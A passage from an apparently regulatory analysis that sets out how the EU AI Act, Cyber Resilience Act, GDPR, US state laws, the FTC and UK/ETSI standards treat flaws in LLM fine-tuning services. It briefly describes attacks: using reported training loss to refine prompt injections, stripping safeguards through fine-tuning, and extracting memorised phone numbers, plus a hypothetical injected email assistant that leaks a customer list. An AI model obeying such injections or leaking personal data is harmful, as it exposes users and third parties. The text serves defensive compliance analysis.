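The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he was well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that seems to be the day the Commission confirmed the requests.

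Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, independent evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright rules. Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

Mondaq's account doesn't mention fine-tuning, and none of the enforcement described here is based on a fine-tuning flaw. A full answer about monitoring should still cover customers' private models, since a vendor that monitors only its chatbot would miss the attacks in this report. In October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48. A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

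The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. A fine-tuning customer who thinks a vendor is hiding a problem can go directly to the regulator. How much the office can do with such tips is uncertain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

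Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that many of the Act's duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market, so a model still in internal testing may not be covered. This gap matters less for fine-tuning services, because their base models are already on sale.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has stricter deadlines, but most fine-tuning services probably fall outside it. The Act covers "products with digital elements", such as phones, routers and installed software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page adds that a full notification is due within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14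 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

The Commission's July guidance separates software that runs on the user's device from software that runs elsewhere. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a program that runs remotely and that the user only accesses isn't a product under the Act. A customer who uploads a training file through a website is using such software.

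There is an exception for a service that processes data remotely if a product would lose one of its functions without the service, and the product's manufacturer designed the service or is responsible for its design. Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions* gives the Act's example of a mobile app that needs its maker's API to perform a function.

This could cover some fine-tuning services. Google, for instance, distributes a software kit that customers install to control Vertex AI, and Unit 42 found the upload flaw in that kit. If the kit counts as a product and one of its functions is starting fine-tuning jobs, the service behind it seems to meet all three conditions. A vendor could argue that the kit is only a convenient way to reach a cloud service. The guidance isn't binding, so a court might have to decide.

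Even if the Act covers a product, the manufacturer wouldn't have to report most of the flaws described so far. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and a researcher who attacks her own test account isn't malicious. The manufacturer must still handle vulnerabilities once the rest of the Act applies in December 2027.

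Cloud companies that this Act does not cover may still have to report significant incidents under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services.

### Data protection

The GDPR applies to a fine-tuning service whenever it handles personal data about people in the EU, regardless of how advanced the model is. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. If a security breach exposes personal data, Article 33 requires the company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell them too.

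These rules apply to memorised text only if the trained model contains personal data. In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected the general claim that trained models do not contain such data. A vendor might make that claim on the grounds that it holds only weights, and that nobody can read an address in them.

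The board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities should consider every means that the vendor or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

That test is hard to pass for a model that customers can fine-tune. Chen's team reported extracting email addresses through a fine-tuning service for under $20, and somebody is surely reasonably likely to use a means that cheap. A vendor that checks for leaks only by prompting its chatbot therefore hasn't shown that the model is anonymous. It should also check for leaks after fine-tuning the model on similar records.

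The same base model could pass in one product and fail in another. Extraction may be very unlikely if a company offers the model only through a chat window with good filters. If the company starts selling fine-tuning, outsiders gain a new means of extraction, and the company would have to assess the model again.

A model that leaks personal data can still be legal under the opinion, because leaking is a separate question from whether the company has a valid reason to process the data and respects people's rights. National authorities are expected to follow the board, but the courts can disagree.

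### American laws

#### State laws about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much larger dangers than a leaked address. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest rules are for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or harm that kills more than 50 people.

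Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. An injection that changes a summary, or a model that recites a phone number, wouldn't count. Safeguard removal is closest to the law's focus, because a customer could retrain a capable model to help with a weapon. But until such help leads to a listed incident, the developer seems to owe the state only a sound plan.

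Huxiu notes that California adds the computation used for retraining to a model's total. A company could therefore cross the threshold by training an existing model much further, but an ordinary fine-tuning job would add almost nothing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar aim but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028. According to Huxiu, developing a model, and not only releasing it, also brings a company under the Illinois law, although the law's main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Audits may matter more for fine-tuning than short reporting deadlines do, because an auditor can ask, before anything goes wrong, how a vendor tests customised models.

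#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which also applies to AI companies. If a vendor claimed to test fine-tuned models for safety, as OpenAI did in 2024, but didn't run the tests, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. It would be harder to show that reporting the training loss is unfair. The FTC would have to prove that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that it isn't outweighed by benefits to others, such as honest customers who find the reported loss useful.

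An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was looking into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This is an inquiry into the industry, not a finding against anyone or a case about fine-tuning.

#### NIST's guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a guide to attacks on machine learning called AI 100-2. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It covers indirect prompt injection and the extraction of training data, as well as defenses and their limits.

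The guide imposes no duties on vendors, but it can still affect a dispute over whether a vendor took reasonable care. A company that had never considered training-data extraction would have trouble calling the attack unforeseeable when a government agency had publicly described it.

### British and European standards

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) is the official text that best fits a fine-tuning service. It says that a developer offering an API to outside customers shall apply controls against attacks through it. It also says developers should check that a model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data. The first provision describes the loss attack fairly well, and the second covers memorised text.

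Under the code, developers should also publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but they don't have to pass the reports they receive on to the government.

ETSI turned the British code into a technical specification in 2025, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary, so "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows them. A large customer can make the standard binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune a model on patients' letters, for example, could require the vendor to comply and to show its test results. Such a contract protects the hospital and its patients, but not a stranger whose address the base model memorised.

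The standard doesn't set a minimum learning rate or limit how precisely a service may report its loss. Such numbers would quickly go out of date and would mean different things on different services. But leaving them out lets a vendor claim to have "appropriate" controls without giving anyone a figure to check.

### The rules applied to two cases

Suppose a vendor that has signed the Code of Practice offers fine-tuning of a recent systemic-risk model in the EU. In one case, a researcher privately shows the vendor that people can use the loss it reports to help write prompt injections, and there is no sign that anyone else has noticed. In the other, the vendor learns from its logs that a criminal fine-tuned the model and recovered 5,000 people's private phone numbers, and it then confirms that the numbers are real.

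| Instrument | Loss leak, no known exploitation | Confirmed extraction of phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Consider it in the risk assessment; no incident to report | Report it if it is a serious incident |
| Code of Practice | Update the model's risk report if the leak undermines it | Same test, with a deadline of up to 15 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Usually no report; a 24-hour warning if the service is within the Act |
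| GDPR | Review security if the leak puts personal data at risk | Probably notify the authority within 72 hours, and the people affected if the risk is high |
| State laws on frontier AI | No report | Probably no report |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Add controls to the interface | Add controls and repeat the tests for leaks |

#### The loss leak

The vendor can deal with this report without telling any regulator. None of these laws or standards sets a clear deadline for the fix, so the vendor could raise its minimum learning rate next week or take 19 weeks, as Google did. The researcher's publication date may therefore be the only firm deadline.

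The GDPR has some relevance because a customer who can read the loss on chosen text could compare several possible phone numbers for the same person and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. Labunets's team didn't test this, but if it worked reliably, the leak would also put personal data at risk, and Article 32 would require the vendor to respond.

Attackers might later use the leak to perfect an injection that makes a company's email assistant send out the company's customer list. The company would have 72 hours to notify its data-protection authority, because it was responsible for that data. But it might never learn that the attacker had used a fine-tuning service, and the vendor might never learn of the attack, leaving it with little to report. The incident reports that these laws require could therefore leave out the service's role.

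#### The phone numbers

The GDPR has the clearest consequences here, but the vendor could raise a serious objection that no data breach occurred. The GDPR requires a breach of security, and the criminal had an account, used permitted settings and received what the model produced. The vendor could therefore say that its security worked as designed and that the problem is with its model.

That argument seems weak. The vendor trained the model not to reveal such data, the criminal got around that training, and 5,000 phone numbers reached someone with no right to them. A cautious vendor would notify the authority within 72 hours and argue about definitions later. It would also have to judge the risk to the people affected. A criminal could use their private numbers for fraud or harassment, so the vendor should probably tell them. If contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, the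 GDPR allows a public announcement instead.

What the vendor must do depends partly on the scale of the leak. The French researcher's experiment revealed one address that was already public, and only her team saw it. The vendor could reasonably conclude that this was unlikely to harm anyone. If the incident counted as a breach at all, the vendor would then have to keep a record of it but not notify the authority.

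Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. The vendor could therefore have to file a second report about the phone numbers, with the AI Office. Signatories to the Code have up to 15 days to report this kind of harm. The vendor may also have to explain why its risk assessment didn't anticipate an attack that researchers had described in 2023.

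The duties are different if the numbers came from a customer's training file. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on letters to patients decides why and how to use that data, and the vendor handles it on the clinic's behalf. The vendor must then tell the clinic without undue delay, and the clinic notifies the authority and, if necessary, its patients. The vendor therefore needs to find out quickly whether the numbers came from the base model or the customer's file, because that determines who must notify the authority.
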